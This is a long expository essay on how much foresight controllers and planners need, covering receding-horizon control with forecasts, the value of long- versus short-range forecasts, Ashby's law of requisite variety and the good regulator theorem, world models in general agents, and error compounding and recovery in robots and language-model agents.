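The table gives average costs per step from Yu and colleagues' formulas, in multiples of the variance of the disturbances.

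| a | r | F | No forecast | 1 step | 3 steps | 10 steps | Perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.38 | 1.62 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.905 | 10.5 | 9.5 | 8.0 | 5.7 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.38 | 4.24 | 0.81 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.498 | 301 | 75 | 4.9 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The bottom row shows that instability makes forecasts of the next few steps extremely valuable and forecasts of later steps nearly worthless. Three steps of forecast cut the cost from 301 to 4.9. Without them, the planner can respond to each disturbance only after it has struck, and needs large pushes to correct an error that keeps doubling. With perfect foresight it hardly needs to push at all, because it can leave the state where the coming disturbances will cancel its drift.

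If the planner saw the state less often, it would have to replace some of this feedback with a forecast of the disturbances.

Yu and colleagues also examine how the required forecast grows with the length of the task. They measure a planner by its dynamic regret, which is its total cost minus that of the best plan made with every disturbance known from the start. Over T steps, the regret of receding-horizon planning with a forecast of k steps is at most proportional to F²ᵏT, plus a constant. A forecast of about log T/(2 log(1/F)) steps therefore keeps the regret for the whole task below a fixed amount, and squaring the length of the task only doubles the forecast needed. In the scalar case with a = 1, a task of a thousand steps needs a forecast of about four steps if r = 1 and 35 if r = 100. For a task of a million steps, the figures are about seven and 69.

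The same growth rate holds if an opponent picks the disturbances from a bounded set to do the most damage. No method can improve on this rate in general, because in some systems every planner needs a forecast whose length grows with log T to keep its regret constant. Yu and colleagues tried the method on a simulated vehicle following a figure of eight for 200 steps, with random noise in its position and speed. The method's regret fell exponentially as they lengthened the forecast.

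The case where the forecast cannot be extended matters even more for the dispute over chaos. A planner with r = 100 who can never see more than ten steps ahead has a loss of 5.7 per step, compared with 5.0 under perfect foresight. The loss stays about 15 per cent higher whether the planner runs for a thousand steps or a million, because feedback keeps removing the effects of the short forecast.

Receding-horizon planning misses patterns that help predict disturbances beyond its forecast window. If a coin toss decides at the outset whether all disturbances will be +1 or all will be −1, the first disturbance reveals the rest, but a planner that uses only the explicit forecasts in its window will ignore this. The best policy also uses the expected values of disturbances beyond the window. In systems of this kind, a planner can therefore gain from noticing regularities even when it cannot extend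 its detailed forecast.

### Forecasts that are wrong

Yu and colleagues assume that every forecast is exact. Zhang, Li and Li (2021), in *On the Regret Analysis of Online LQR Control with Predictions*, allow errors in the forecasts of disturbances and let the costs change over time, so the planner knows only the costs within its window. Their upper limit on regret has two parts. The first comes from what lies outside the window and shrinks exponentially as the window lengthens. The second comes from forecast errors. An error of a given size adds exponentially less to this part the further ahead it lies, because the planner gives distant forecasts little weight.

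But distant forecasts usually contain larger errors, so lengthening the window can reduce the first part while increasing the second. Zhang and colleagues recommend a long window when the disturbances are large compared with the forecast errors and a short one otherwise. In their simulations, a longer window helped a great deal with accurate forecasts but little with noisy ones.

The scalar case gives a more exact rule. Knowing a disturbance i steps further off saves an amount proportional to F²ⁱ times its variance, while acting on a faulty forecast of it as if it were true loses an amount proportional to F²ⁱ times the forecast's mean squared error. If errors about different disturbances are unrelated, a forecast is therefore worth using for as long as its mean squared error is smaller than that of the long-run average, which is the condition that defines the prediction horizon.

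Beyond that horizon, a detailed simulation of a chaotic system amounts to a random draw from the states the system might be in. Its mean squared error is about twice what it would be if the forecast were simply the average of those states, which helps explain why weather simulations do so badly at ten days. A planner who takes such forecasts at face value will do worse than one who ignores them. A more careful planner would adjust each forecast towards the average, adjusting less reliable forecasts more, so that a longer forecast could become useless but not harmful.

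Chaos does set the length of the window, as the sceptics would expect, but how much the planner loses by this depends on F. F depends on how fast errors grow in the system under control and how much effort it takes to correct them, not on how chaotic the disturbances are. A ship's autopilot cannot predict next week's gusts, but it does not need to if it can turn the rudder with little effort when they arrive.

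### When changing course is expensive

The economist Kenneth Arrow was a military weather forecaster during the Second World War. Some of his colleagues had to forecast the weather a month ahead. When statisticians found that these forecasts were no better than chance, the forecasters asked to stop making them. According to Arrow, they were told that the commanding general knew the forecasts were no good but needed them "for planning purposes".

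Millner and Heyen (2021), in *Prediction*, doubt that uncertainty about the distant future creates a need for forecasts of it. A planner who can still adjust a week ahead will have a better forecast by then than a year ahead. One objection is that late adjustments are expensive. A firm can meet a small change in demand with overtime, but a large one means hiring people, buying machines and finding suppliers, all of which cost more in a hurry. Millner and Heyen's model is designed to account for these costs.

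In each period the planner chooses a number X, such as the firm's output. The best choice for that period is θ, which depends on conditions the planner cannot control. The planner loses ½(X − θ)² for being wrong and ½α(change in X)² for adjusting, so one large change costs more than several small ones that add up to the same amount. Fresh forecasts of every future period arrive each period, and the planner discounts future losses by a factor β per period. In the paper's 2018 draft, Millner and Heyen derive the best rule:

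new X = c × old X + b₀μ₀ + b₁μ₁ + b₂μ₂ + …,

where μₜ is the current best estimate of θ in t periods' time, and

c = [1 + α(1 + β) − √((1 + α(1 + β))² − 4α²β)] / (2αβ), bₜ = (c/α)(cβ)ᵗ.

The weights add up to 1, so the new choice is an average of the old choice and the estimates.

Suppose the adjustment cost α is 3 and the discount factor is 0.95. This adjustment cost is high. If θ varied randomly from period to period, the planner's choices would have less than a tenth of its variance. The rule gives a weight of 0.576 to the old choice, 0.192 to the current period, and 0.105, 0.057 and 0.031 to the next three periods. Each further period gets about 0.55 times the weight of the one before, so all periods five or more ahead together get about 2 per cent of the total.

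This problem has the same structure as the control problem. Adjusting X corresponds to the push, and movements in θ correspond to the disturbances. Without discounting, c is 0.38 when α = 1 and 0.905 when α = 100, the same values as F in the system with a = 1.

A small weight in the rule does not show that a long-range forecast is worth little, however. The distant future is usually more uncertain, so there is more to learn about it. Millner and Heyen therefore calculate the value of a slight improvement in forecasts made m periods ahead, relative to the same improvement one period ahead. If the planner starts out knowing almost nothing about the very distant future, the ratio is

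(β/φ)ᵐ⁻¹ × [1 − (c²β)ᵐ] / (1 − c²β).

Discounting, represented by β, favours short lead times. The number φ describes how quickly the planner's knowledge declines with each period ahead when it has no forecasts. At φ = 0.9, the variance of its beliefs rises by about 5 per cent per period. This growing variance favours long lead times, because forecasts have more uncertainty to remove.

The fraction after the multiplication sign is the early-warning term. An early forecast improves every adjustment up to the event, so the planner can change course gradually and at lower cost. The term rises with lead time, and rises faster when adjustment costs are higher. With α = 3 and β = 0.95, this term alone makes two periods' notice worth 32 per cent more than one period's, and longer notice can raise that premium to at most 46 per cent. If φ = 0.9 as well, a slight improvement in forecasting ten periods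 ahead is worth about 2.4 times as much as the same improvement one period ahead.

So far this supports the general, but the calculation treats each improvement as if no other forecasts existed. In practice, a planner replaces a forecast made ten periods ahead with one made nine periods ahead, then eight, and so on. To account for this, Millner and Heyen give the planner a fixed total amount of forecast precision to divide among lead times. The planner now puts most of it into forecasts one to four periods ahead and very little into any beyond ten. This holds even when adjustment costs are very high or uncertainty grows fast enough that the earlier calculation found the distant forecast more valuable to improve. Good short-range forecasts inform the current decision and also correct the errors of long-range ones before the event arrives, while long-range forecasts cannot correct short-range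 errors.

The result depends on the forecasts being fairly informative. In the main calculation, the forecasts together are as precise as the planner's existing beliefs about the current period. The published paper's appendix also considers a planner whose existing beliefs are fifty times as precise as all the forecasts together. In that case the forecasts barely substitute for one another, and longer lead times regain much of their value. Millner and Heyen call this case unrealistic, because people's beliefs about matters such as the climate mostly come from forecasts. That seems right for climate but less certain for wars or inventions, where forecasts may add little to a knowledge of past frequencies. The model also leaves out the cost of improving forecasts. A unit of precision about the weather in ten weeks would presumably cost far more than a unit about tomorrow's, which strengthens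 the case for short-range forecasts.

The shape of the adjustment cost also matters. If two small changes cost as much as one large change, there is no benefit in starting early, and short-range forecasts can replace long-range ones completely. If every change carries a fixed charge, however small the change, the planner would adjust rarely and in large jumps. A firm that can afford to move its factory only once in twenty years, for example, has good reason to care about conditions in year ten. Millner and Heyen did not solve this case, which is harder to analyse, but they expect discounting to be the main thing that reduces the value of distant forecasts. At a discount factor of 0.95, a forecast ten periods ahead would keep 63 per cent of the value of a forecast one period ahead.

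### The worth of the last state

A planner with a short window or a rapidly falling weight still needs knowledge of the distant future, and some of that knowledge is in the terminal cost. A reservoir manager who plans a week ahead and gives no value to water left at the end of the week will always plan to run the turbines and sell the electricity. Even with perfect forecasts for the week and hourly revisions to the plan, the manager can reach the dry season with an empty reservoir.

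In the scalar system, a short planning window can fail badly even when the forecast is perfect. Take a = 2 and r = 100, with an initial error of 1, no disturbances and zero terminal cost. A planner that looks one step ahead never pushes, because a push is penalized immediately and all its benefits come after the plan ends. With a two-step window, the planner pushes by 0.02, and the error grows to 1.98 instead of 2. The table shows the results for longer windows.

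| Steps in the window | Terminal cost | Factor by which the error changes each step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 2.00 |
| 2 | none | 1.98 |
| 3 | none | 1.91 |
| 4 | none | 1.67 |
| 5 | none | 1.19 |
| 6 | none | 0.76 |
| 1 | 301x² | 0.50 |

With a window of five steps or fewer, the error grows without limit, because each new plan postpones the high-cost actions and the planner replaces it before carrying them out. A window of six steps is long enough to bring the error under control. A planner that looks only one step ahead does better than one with a six-step window if it includes the eventual cost of ending with an error of x, which is 301x². The coefficient 301 is P, the solution of the equation given earlier, and Yu and colleagues' planner uses it as its terminal cost.

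P summarises how the system behaves from the end of the window onwards, without forecasting any particular disturbance. A planner can calculate it only by assuming that the growth factor and the penalty for pushing will stay the same. This is general long-range knowledge, like knowing that summers are dry without knowing when it will next rain.

The estimate of the terminal cost can also be rough. With a one-step window, any terminal cost above 100x² makes the error shrink, so the planner could underestimate the true figure by a factor of almost three and still keep control. Overestimating is even safer in this example, since it only makes the planner push harder than it should. Zhang and colleagues take advantage of this in a planner that does not know the costs beyond its window. It uses the terminal cost that would be right if those costs were always at their maximum. They prove that this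 keeps the system stable, and that the loss from not knowing the later costs falls exponentially as the window lengthens.

In a linear system, a planner can replace a long forecast with a short one and a cautious estimate of the value of each final state. Such an estimate may be much harder to find elsewhere. No one-line equation gives the value of a chess position, a company's reputation or an alliance, and much of strategic judgement may consist of estimating such values well. An agent that did this better than its rivals would have a long-term advantage without forecasting distant events. Barak and Edelman's argument, which treats long-range decisions as if they were long-range forecasts, does not rule out such an advantage.

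### Cliffs and dead ends

All three sets of results rely on assumptions that often don't hold for real planners. Yu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues assume that the planner knows exactly how the system responds to its actions, that this response never changes, and that there is no limit on how strong those actions can be. Millner and Heyen assume that the planner's choices do not affect the conditions it is adapting to. They think their model suits a town adapting to a changing climate, but not the world as a whole deciding how much to emit.

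Quadratic costs are also smooth, so the penalty rises with the size of the error without sudden jumps. The planner can always recover from an error at a finite penalty, so a late correction adds to the total but remains possible.

A planner needs to see further ahead when some mistakes cannot be undone. A train travelling at 50 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by half a metre per second every second, needs 100 seconds and 2.5 kilometres to stop. If the driver can see an obstruction only 30 seconds ahead, revising the plan every tenth of a second will not prevent the collision. The useful horizon is at least the stopping time, and the weights that fall by half at every step no longer determine it.

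However, the driver can avoid the obstruction without foreseeing it, wherever it is, by slowing down until the stopping distance is shorter than the visible distance. In receding-horizon planning, this means assigning a prohibitive terminal cost to any state from which the train could not stop within the track already known to be clear. This makes the journey slower, and it requires knowing in advance how well the brakes work and which states cannot be recovered from.

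Relying on short-range forecasts also requires that the planner can change the decision later. *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021), a summary from the American Economic Association, points out that a farmer has to choose a crop at the start of the season and cannot change it two months later if the rain fails. For that decision, a forecast of next week's weather is no substitute for a forecast of the season.

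## What a regulator must know and be able to do

The train driver who slows down instead of trying to foresee obstructions still has to know how well the brakes work, and the brakes have to be strong enough. Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, produced several theorems about how much a controller must know and how many different responses it needs. These theorems help to settle whether a controller needs no prediction at all or only replaces long-range forecasts with short-range models.

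### Counting disturbances and responses

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby described regulation as a game in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). A disturber moves first, the regulator sees the move and responds, and a table gives the outcome of each pair of moves. Variety is the number of states an observer can tell apart, or the logarithm of that number. A disturber with nine moves has a variety of nine, or about 3.2 bits.

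Suppose the disturbance is a number from 0 to 8, the regulator can subtract 0, 1 or 2 from it, and the outcome is what remains. A regulator that wants as few different outcomes as possible can play like this:

| Disturbance | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount subtracted | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Outcome | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

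Three outcomes remain, and no strategy leaves fewer. If the regulator always gives the same response, the nine disturbances lead to nine different outcomes. Each response can therefore produce a given outcome from only one disturbance, and three responses can produce it from at most three. Nine disturbances leave at least 9/3 = 3 outcomes, or about 1.6 bits. Ashby calls the general rule the law of requisite variety. With each variety V written as a logarithm, it is

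V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses).

The law sets a minimum number of outcomes, which the regulator may be unable to reach. In Ashby's table of nine disturbances and three responses, the best strategy still leaves five outcomes, because the entries don't repeat in a way that allows fewer. The law also applies only to the number of outcomes, not to how good they are. In the subtraction game, if only outcomes below 4 are survivable, no strategy protects against a disturbance of 6 or more.

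The floor is lower if the system itself absorbs some disturbances. If a fixed response turns *k* different disturbances into the same outcome, Ashby subtracts a further log *k*. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an online summary, attributes this term to buffering. A tortoise's shell reduces the effect of many different blows and bites to almost nothing without any information about them, whereas a fencer without armour has to see and parry each thrust. A robust plan works partly like the shell, so a planner with one needs fewer distinct responses.

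### From ships to societies

Ashby's exercises apply the law to larger systems. A ship's bridge can order one of nine engine speeds every five seconds and one of fifty rudder positions every second, a total variety of about 6.3 bits per second. If these controls normally keep the ship safe, then the variety of the gusts, traffic and shoals that require a response is normally no greater than that.

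In another exercise, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. The general's signallers can bring in 576,000 bits a day, and the general can dictate 360,000 bits of orders. Neither the signallers nor the dictation can carry even a tenth of the ten million bits needed to answer every manoeuvre. The figures are invented, and a real general could ignore most manoeuvres and leave many responses to subordinates.

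Ashby also applied the law to dictators. He wrote that Hitler, as a regulator, had the control of "just 1 man-power, and no more", although people commonly said that his control over Germany was total. Ashby admitted that the statement would have to be tested in the future, and said that its chief virtue for the time being was that it was exact.

The exactness is illusory, because nobody knows how to count the variety of a country. A ministry that follows total employment distinguishes far fewer disturbances than one that follows every worker, and neither description is the correct one. The buffering term is also unknown, because nobody can list all the disturbances that families, firms and markets absorb without instructions. *Ashby's law of requisite variety* (Berrisford, 2019) calls the law's applications to institutions and nations "more art than science". For an economy, the law supports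 the qualitative point that a central authority with a few instruments cannot respond separately to each of many different shocks, but it does not establish how many instruments would be enough.

### Acting on the error or on its cause

The regulator in Ashby's game detects each disturbance before it does any harm, but a thermostat controlling a water bath cannot. If someone puts a cold flask into the bath, the thermostat can respond only after the water has begun to cool.

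Ashby shows that regulation driven by error can never be perfect. If a thermostat held the temperature exactly constant, the temperature would carry no information about disturbances for the thermostat to respond to. Small errors have to occur so that the regulator can prevent large ones. This is good enough when harm increases gradually, as when an animal loses some water long before it dies of thirst, but not when the smallest error is fatal.

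Regulation can in principle be perfect if it responds to the cause of an error rather than to the error itself. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, call regulation by error "primitive and demonstrably inferior" and give the example of a cow. A centre in the cow's brain increases heat production when the blood cools. But if ice-cold air blows past the cow, its blood temperature rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin have already detected the cold.

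Feedback falls short of foresight in this precise sense, but a very short forecast can close most of the gap. The cow needs to feel the cold air before its blood cools, and a forecast of the winter would add little. In Yu and colleagues' scalar system, too, forecasting a single step ahead achieves most of the possible improvement when the penalty on control effort is low. A regulator that takes longer to respond needs an earlier warning, as in Ashby's example of merchants who cabled ahead so that a port could prepare for a ship with a perishable cargo.

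### Learning the pattern of a disturbance

Error-driven regulators can do better when a disturbance persists. Suppose the next error is *x* + *u* + *w*, where *x* is the present error, *u* is the controller's push and *w* is a constant disturbance of unknown size. A controller that sets *u* = −*x* leaves a permanent error of *w*. If the controller also has a memory *m*, which starts at zero and increases by a quarter of the error at every step, it can set *u* = −*x* − *m*. The error then shrinks to zero and *m* settles at *w*. The controller has estimated the disturbance from the early errors, so it can keep cancelling the disturbance after the error is gone.

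In 1976 the control theorists Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved the internal model principle for linear systems. A controller can eliminate the error from a persistent disturbance, and keep doing so when the controlled system's properties change slightly, only if its feedback loop contains a copy of the process that generates the disturbance. For a constant disturbance, the copy is a memory that holds a value. For a steady vibration, it is an oscillator with the same frequency. Muramatsu's controller for nearly repeating disturbances relies on the same idea.

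The designer needs to know what kind of disturbance to expect, but not how large it will be or when it will start. This is much less than a forecast or a general model of the world. *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* notes that cognitive scientists have nevertheless cited the principle, along with Conant and Ashby's theorem, as mathematical support for the view that good behaviour requires internal models. But the principle covers only the complete rejection of a particular class of disturbances, and most organisms can survive with some error.

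### What one bit of observation is worth

Working at MIT in 1999, Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, measured the value of feedback in terms of entropy. Entropy is the average number of bits needed to specify a system's state, so it is high when many states are about equally likely. If ΔH is the amount by which a controller reduces this uncertainty, then

ΔH(closed loop) ≤ ΔH(open loop) + I.

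Here ΔH(open loop) is the largest reduction in entropy that any controller could achieve without observing the system, and I is the information, in bits, that the controller gathers about the system's state. Each bit gathered therefore lets the controller reduce the entropy by at most one more bit.

A switch that is equally likely to be on or off has an entropy of one bit. A controller that can only flip the switch or leave it alone cannot reduce this entropy without looking, since the switch remains equally likely to be on or off. If the controller looks first, it can flip the switch only when the switch is on, so the switch always ends up off. Looking gives the controller one bit of information, which it uses to remove one bit of entropy, the most the bound allows.

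If the controller could also force the switch off from either position, it would not need to observe the position first. The open-loop term covers actions like this, which bring many states into one. A tortoise's shell does much the same to blows, as does a pinball flipper that catches the ball from many paths. The value of observation therefore depends on the actions available. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, a longer paper by Touchette and Lloyd, takes the open-loop term as the maximum over all starting distributions, so the bound can be higher than what the controller can achieve in a particular case.

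In a chaotic system, small nudges don't bring states together in this way, so the controller needs observations. Touchette and Lloyd apply their bound to Ott, Grebogi and Yorke's method for controlling the model animal population. Nudges made without observations only add to the disturbances. To control the population, the controller must get enough information at each step to offset the growth of its uncertainty. When r = 3.9, deviations near the target are multiplied by 1.9 each year, so the controller needs at least 0.93 bits a year, the same as in the data-rate theorem.

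These bits describe the system's present state, and the bound does not require the controller to know anything about the distant future. It also doesn't establish that the controller has a model. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, a 2025 guide to the theorem, examines whether bringing about an outcome implies modelling the environment. Touchette and Lloyd's result implies only that a controller that does better than the best open-loop control must have an internal state correlated with the system's. For example, a photocell that lights up when a door opens has one bit of information about the door without having a model of how doors behave.

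### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby's title makes a stronger claim, that every good regulator must be a model of the system it regulates. In their theorem, the system's state S and the regulator's response R together determine an outcome Z, and the best regulators minimise the entropy of Z. Conant and Ashby prove that the simplest of these always gives the same response to the same state, so R is a function of S.

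To prove this, suppose that in some state the regulator sometimes chooses a response leading to outcome A and sometimes one leading to outcome B. It could instead always choose the one whose outcome is already more common overall. That would make the outcomes more uneven and reduce their entropy, so the original regulator was not the best. In each state, then, all the responses that a best regulator uses must lead to the same outcome, and it can keep one of them and drop the rest without doing worse.

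Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model because a mapping takes each state of the system to one of the regulator's actions. They concede that some equally successful regulators are not models, but call them unnecessarily complex.

John Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) objects that this falls far short of what people usually mean by a model. The proof assumes that the regulator can see the system's state perfectly, and a device that copied the state to its output would qualify. So would a regulator that gives the same response in every state, since a constant is a function. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) adds that the theorem's premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings. These objections are correct. The theorem shows that randomness doesn't help a regulator that sees everything, but it doesn't show that the regulator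 must understand the system.

Wentworth proposes conditions under which a regulator would need a model. The regulator receives some information early and must store what it will need when it acts, keeping as little as possible. Later it learns which of many possible problems it has to solve, and it must solve it optimally. Similarly, a doctor who takes notes before knowing which treatments will be available has to record everything about the illness that could affect the choice. Wentworth proves that, if the possible problems are varied enough, the smallest sufficient memory is equivalent to the full set of probabilities that the early information gives for the system's state.

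*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves that an observer can interpret any successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently. But the beliefs may be trivial. A doorstop, for example, counts as a regulator with one unchanging belief. The paper therefore rejects Conant and Ashby's advice that designers should always begin by building a model.

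### What agents with many goals must learn

Wentworth's condition that a regulator must be ready for many problems reappears in recent work at Google DeepMind. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent given goals with several steps, such as cleaning the kitchen, then the living room, and then returning to a charger. "World model" is a loose term, as Zhu points out in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026). Richens and colleagues use it to mean an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state will lead to a given next state.

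They prove that anyone who can see how such an agent responds to different goals can recover these probabilities. If the agent handles all goals of up to *n* steps, and succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the limit is 0.24 for goals of 11 steps and 0.07 for goals of 101 steps.

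The method in effect offers the agent a series of bets. Suppose the agent must try an action 100 times from the same state, and can aim for either at most *r* successes or more than *r*. When *r* is small, a competent agent aims for more than *r*, and as *r* rises it eventually switches. If it switches at about 30, the action must succeed about 30 per cent of the time. An agent whose choices didn't reflect this probability would pick the wrong bet too often.

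Richens and colleagues tested a version of this method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

Richens and colleagues prove that an agent whose goals all concern the very next step can be optimal even though its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities of different outcomes. It has to know which action is most likely to succeed, but not how likely that is. Similarly, a thermostat can turn on the heating when a room is cold without knowing how likely this is to warm the room. Simple control can therefore work without a predictive model, but an agent that can steer towards many different multi-step goals must have one.

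Even then, the model only has to predict one step ahead. Longer goals require it to be more accurate, but not to forecast where the agent will be after a hundred steps. As on the pinball table, small errors multiply only if the agent chains its predictions together instead of observing and correcting after each step. Flexible steering thus replaces long-range prediction with short-range prediction, which chaos limits much less.

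The theorem shows that the agent's behaviour encodes the model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan. It also assumes that the agent can see the whole state of its environment, although *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to environments the agent can only partly observe.

Even short-range models can be hard to learn. Richens and colleagues argue that training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its world, which may be complex and open to outside influences, and data about it may be scarce. An agent that cannot learn the model in advance has to learn while acting, only as fast as the world responds. Their proof also assumes that the probabilities governing the environment never change. Richens and Everitt had shown in 2024 that an agent needs a causal model to adapt to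 a wide enough range of changes in its environment. It has to know which variables influence which others, which an agent doesn't need to know to pursue every goal optimally in a single fixed environment.

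## Acting with and without feedback in AI agents and robots

An agent that predicts only one step ahead still has to get every step right, or notice and repair its mistakes. Suppose a task has 500 steps, each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time, and a single unrepaired mistake ruins the result. Without repairs, the chance of success is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent. If the agent catches and repairs 95 per cent of its mistakes, one step in 2,000 stays wrong, and the chance rises to 0.9995⁵⁰⁰, or about 78 per cent.

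When an agent cannot repair its mistakes, the length of task it can complete depends steeply on its accuracy. Sinha, Arun and colleagues show in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) that if each step succeeds independently with probability p, the agent has a probability s of completing a task of about ln s / ln p steps. At 99 per cent accuracy it has even odds of completing 69 steps, and at 99.9 per cent, 693. This tenfold improvement would appear as a gain of less than one percentage point on a test of single steps. If the agent repairs 95 per cent of its mistakes, it can complete a task twenty times as long, even though its first attempts are no more accurate.

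How often the agent checks its work also matters. Suppose it runs a test at regular intervals and, when a test fails, returns to the last good point and repeats the steps from there. With 99 per cent accuracy per step, a 500-step task takes the following amount of work on average:

| Steps between tests | Steps needed to complete the task |
|---|---|
| 10 | 553 |
| 50 | 826 |
| 100 | 1,366 |
| 500 | about 76,000 |

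In the bottom row, the agent runs the whole task open-loop and starts again until a run happens to contain no mistakes.

These calculations assume that mistakes are independent, that tests are reliable and that the agent can undo its work. An agent that has misread its instructions will probably write a test that repeats the misreading. If one of the steps is sending an email, the agent can't undo that step.

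### Learning what to do after a mistake

An agent that observes the state at every step can still fail if it does not know how to respond to what it observes. This problem is common in imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert's actions. A program that learns to drive from recordings of a good driver has almost no examples of a car halfway off the road. If the car drifts there, the program has little to copy, and its next action may take the car further off.

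Suppose a program that imitates an expert chooses wrongly with probability ε in the situations that the expert meets. Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell showed in 2010 that it can make as many as T²ε mistakes on average over T steps, as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. T is squared because the program has a risk ε of leaving the expert's path at each of the T steps, and after leaving it may go wrong at every remaining step.

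In some problems, one mistake can lead to many more. Ross and colleagues cite a 2006 example in which a program learns to predict each item in a sequence from the correct previous item, but in use has only its own previous prediction. For a training error rate of 0.1 per cent, their formula gives an average of 4.7 mistakes over 100 steps and 17.7 over 200. The averages would be 0.1 and 0.2 if mistakes did not lead to further mistakes.

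Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects examples of how to recover:

1. The program learns from the expert's demonstrations.
2. The program acts on its own and gets into situations that the expert would have avoided.
3. The expert says what to do in each of those situations.
4. The program learns again from all the examples so far, and the process returns to step 2.

After enough rounds, the program's total penalty over a task of T steps exceeds the expert's by at most about uTε. Here ε is the program's error rate in the situations its own actions lead to, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the penalty if the expert takes over immediately. If the expert can always get back on course within a few steps, u stays small however long the task is, and the limit grows in proportion to T. Ross and colleagues used the method to train programs that steered a car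 in a racing game and played *Super Mario Bros.*, and it did better than earlier methods.

The improvement depends on mistakes being recoverable, because corrective examples can only teach an agent recoveries that its environment allows. If the car has gone over a cliff, the expert can do no better than the program, so u can be as large as the number of steps remaining, and the bound grows with T² again.

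### Robots that look twice a second

Many robots now run on large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These networks usually produce a short sequence of movements at a time, which engineers call action chunking. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) uses a model called π0.5 that plans 50 movements, or one second, at a time. Usually, the robot makes the first 25 movements without using any new camera images, which takes half a second, and then stops while the model computes a new sequence from the latest images.

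One reason for this is that the robot needs a movement every 20 milliseconds, but π0.5 takes 76 milliseconds to compute a sequence, and sending data over the network adds another 10 to 20.

Planning more often can also make the robot's movements worse. Suppose the robot has started to move its hand over an obstacle and its next plan goes under it. Either route would work, but switching partway requires a violent jerk, and averaging the two may send the hand into the obstacle. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) describes the same problem, in which two plans are each a sensible continuation of the robot's past actions but are incompatible with each other. Engineers therefore have to trade smooth movement against quick reactions. Receding-horizon planning in the linear systems described earlier avoids this conflict because there is a single best plan, so the planner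 can replace its plan at every step.

Black and colleagues' method, real-time chunking, reduces the conflict. The model starts computing the next sequence while the robot is still carrying out the current one. The new sequence must continue from the movements the robot will have made by the time the computation ends, which the model treats as fixed. The rest of the old plan has less influence the further ahead it reaches, so the robot can still react to new images. *Learning Native Continuation for Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2026) describes the outcome as partial agreement with the earlier plan.

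Black and colleagues built 12 simulated tasks to measure how much frequent replanning helps. The tasks involved throwing, catching and balancing, with random noise added to the movements. Each plan covered eight movements, and the researchers varied how many of these the simulated robot made before switching to a new plan. With real-time chunking, shortening this interval always raised the success rate. Only one rival method improved as consistently, and it needed far more computation. Simply switching to each new plan as it arrived did not bring the full benefit.

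They then ran 480 trials on a real two-armed robot, which folded laundry, plugged in network cables, made a bed, moved dishes into a sink and lit a candle with a match. In some trials they added a delay of 100 or 200 milliseconds, as a larger model or a distant server might. The delay did not slow real-time chunking, but it slowed the stop-and-start method in proportion to its length. Two methods that averaged successive plans shook the robot so hard that they triggered its safety stop.

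The robot could try again after a failure in every task except lighting the candle. In most of the tasks that allowed retries, the stop-and-start method made more mistakes but, given enough time, reached a score similar to that of real-time chunking. Bed-making was an exception, and real-time chunking scored higher. Real-time chunking also succeeded much more often at lighting the candle, where a broken match ended the attempt.

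Total delays of around 300 milliseconds did little harm because the objects, such as a half-folded shirt, mostly stayed as they were while the model computed. The delay bound from stick balancing is therefore close to one for a shirt, whereas it would be about 20 for a 10 cm stick. Real-time chunking could not reduce that bound.

### Language models that follow a plan

A language model can also fail at a long task when it has a perfect plan and all the knowledge it needs. To test this, Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model got no feedback on whether its total was right, so the exercise measured how reliably it could carry out a plan without outside correction.

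All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B from the Chinese company Alibaba, had a less than even chance of having made no mistakes. The models' accuracy fell as the exercise went on, though a constant accuracy of about 95.5 per cent per turn would have given the same result.

Sinha and colleagues suspected that the models were reacting to their own mistakes. They rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the model's previous answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the record contained, the more new errors the model made, an effect they call self-conditioning. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to whatever total it had, so carrying a wrong total forward did not count as a new error. Language models learn to continue a text in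 the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them.

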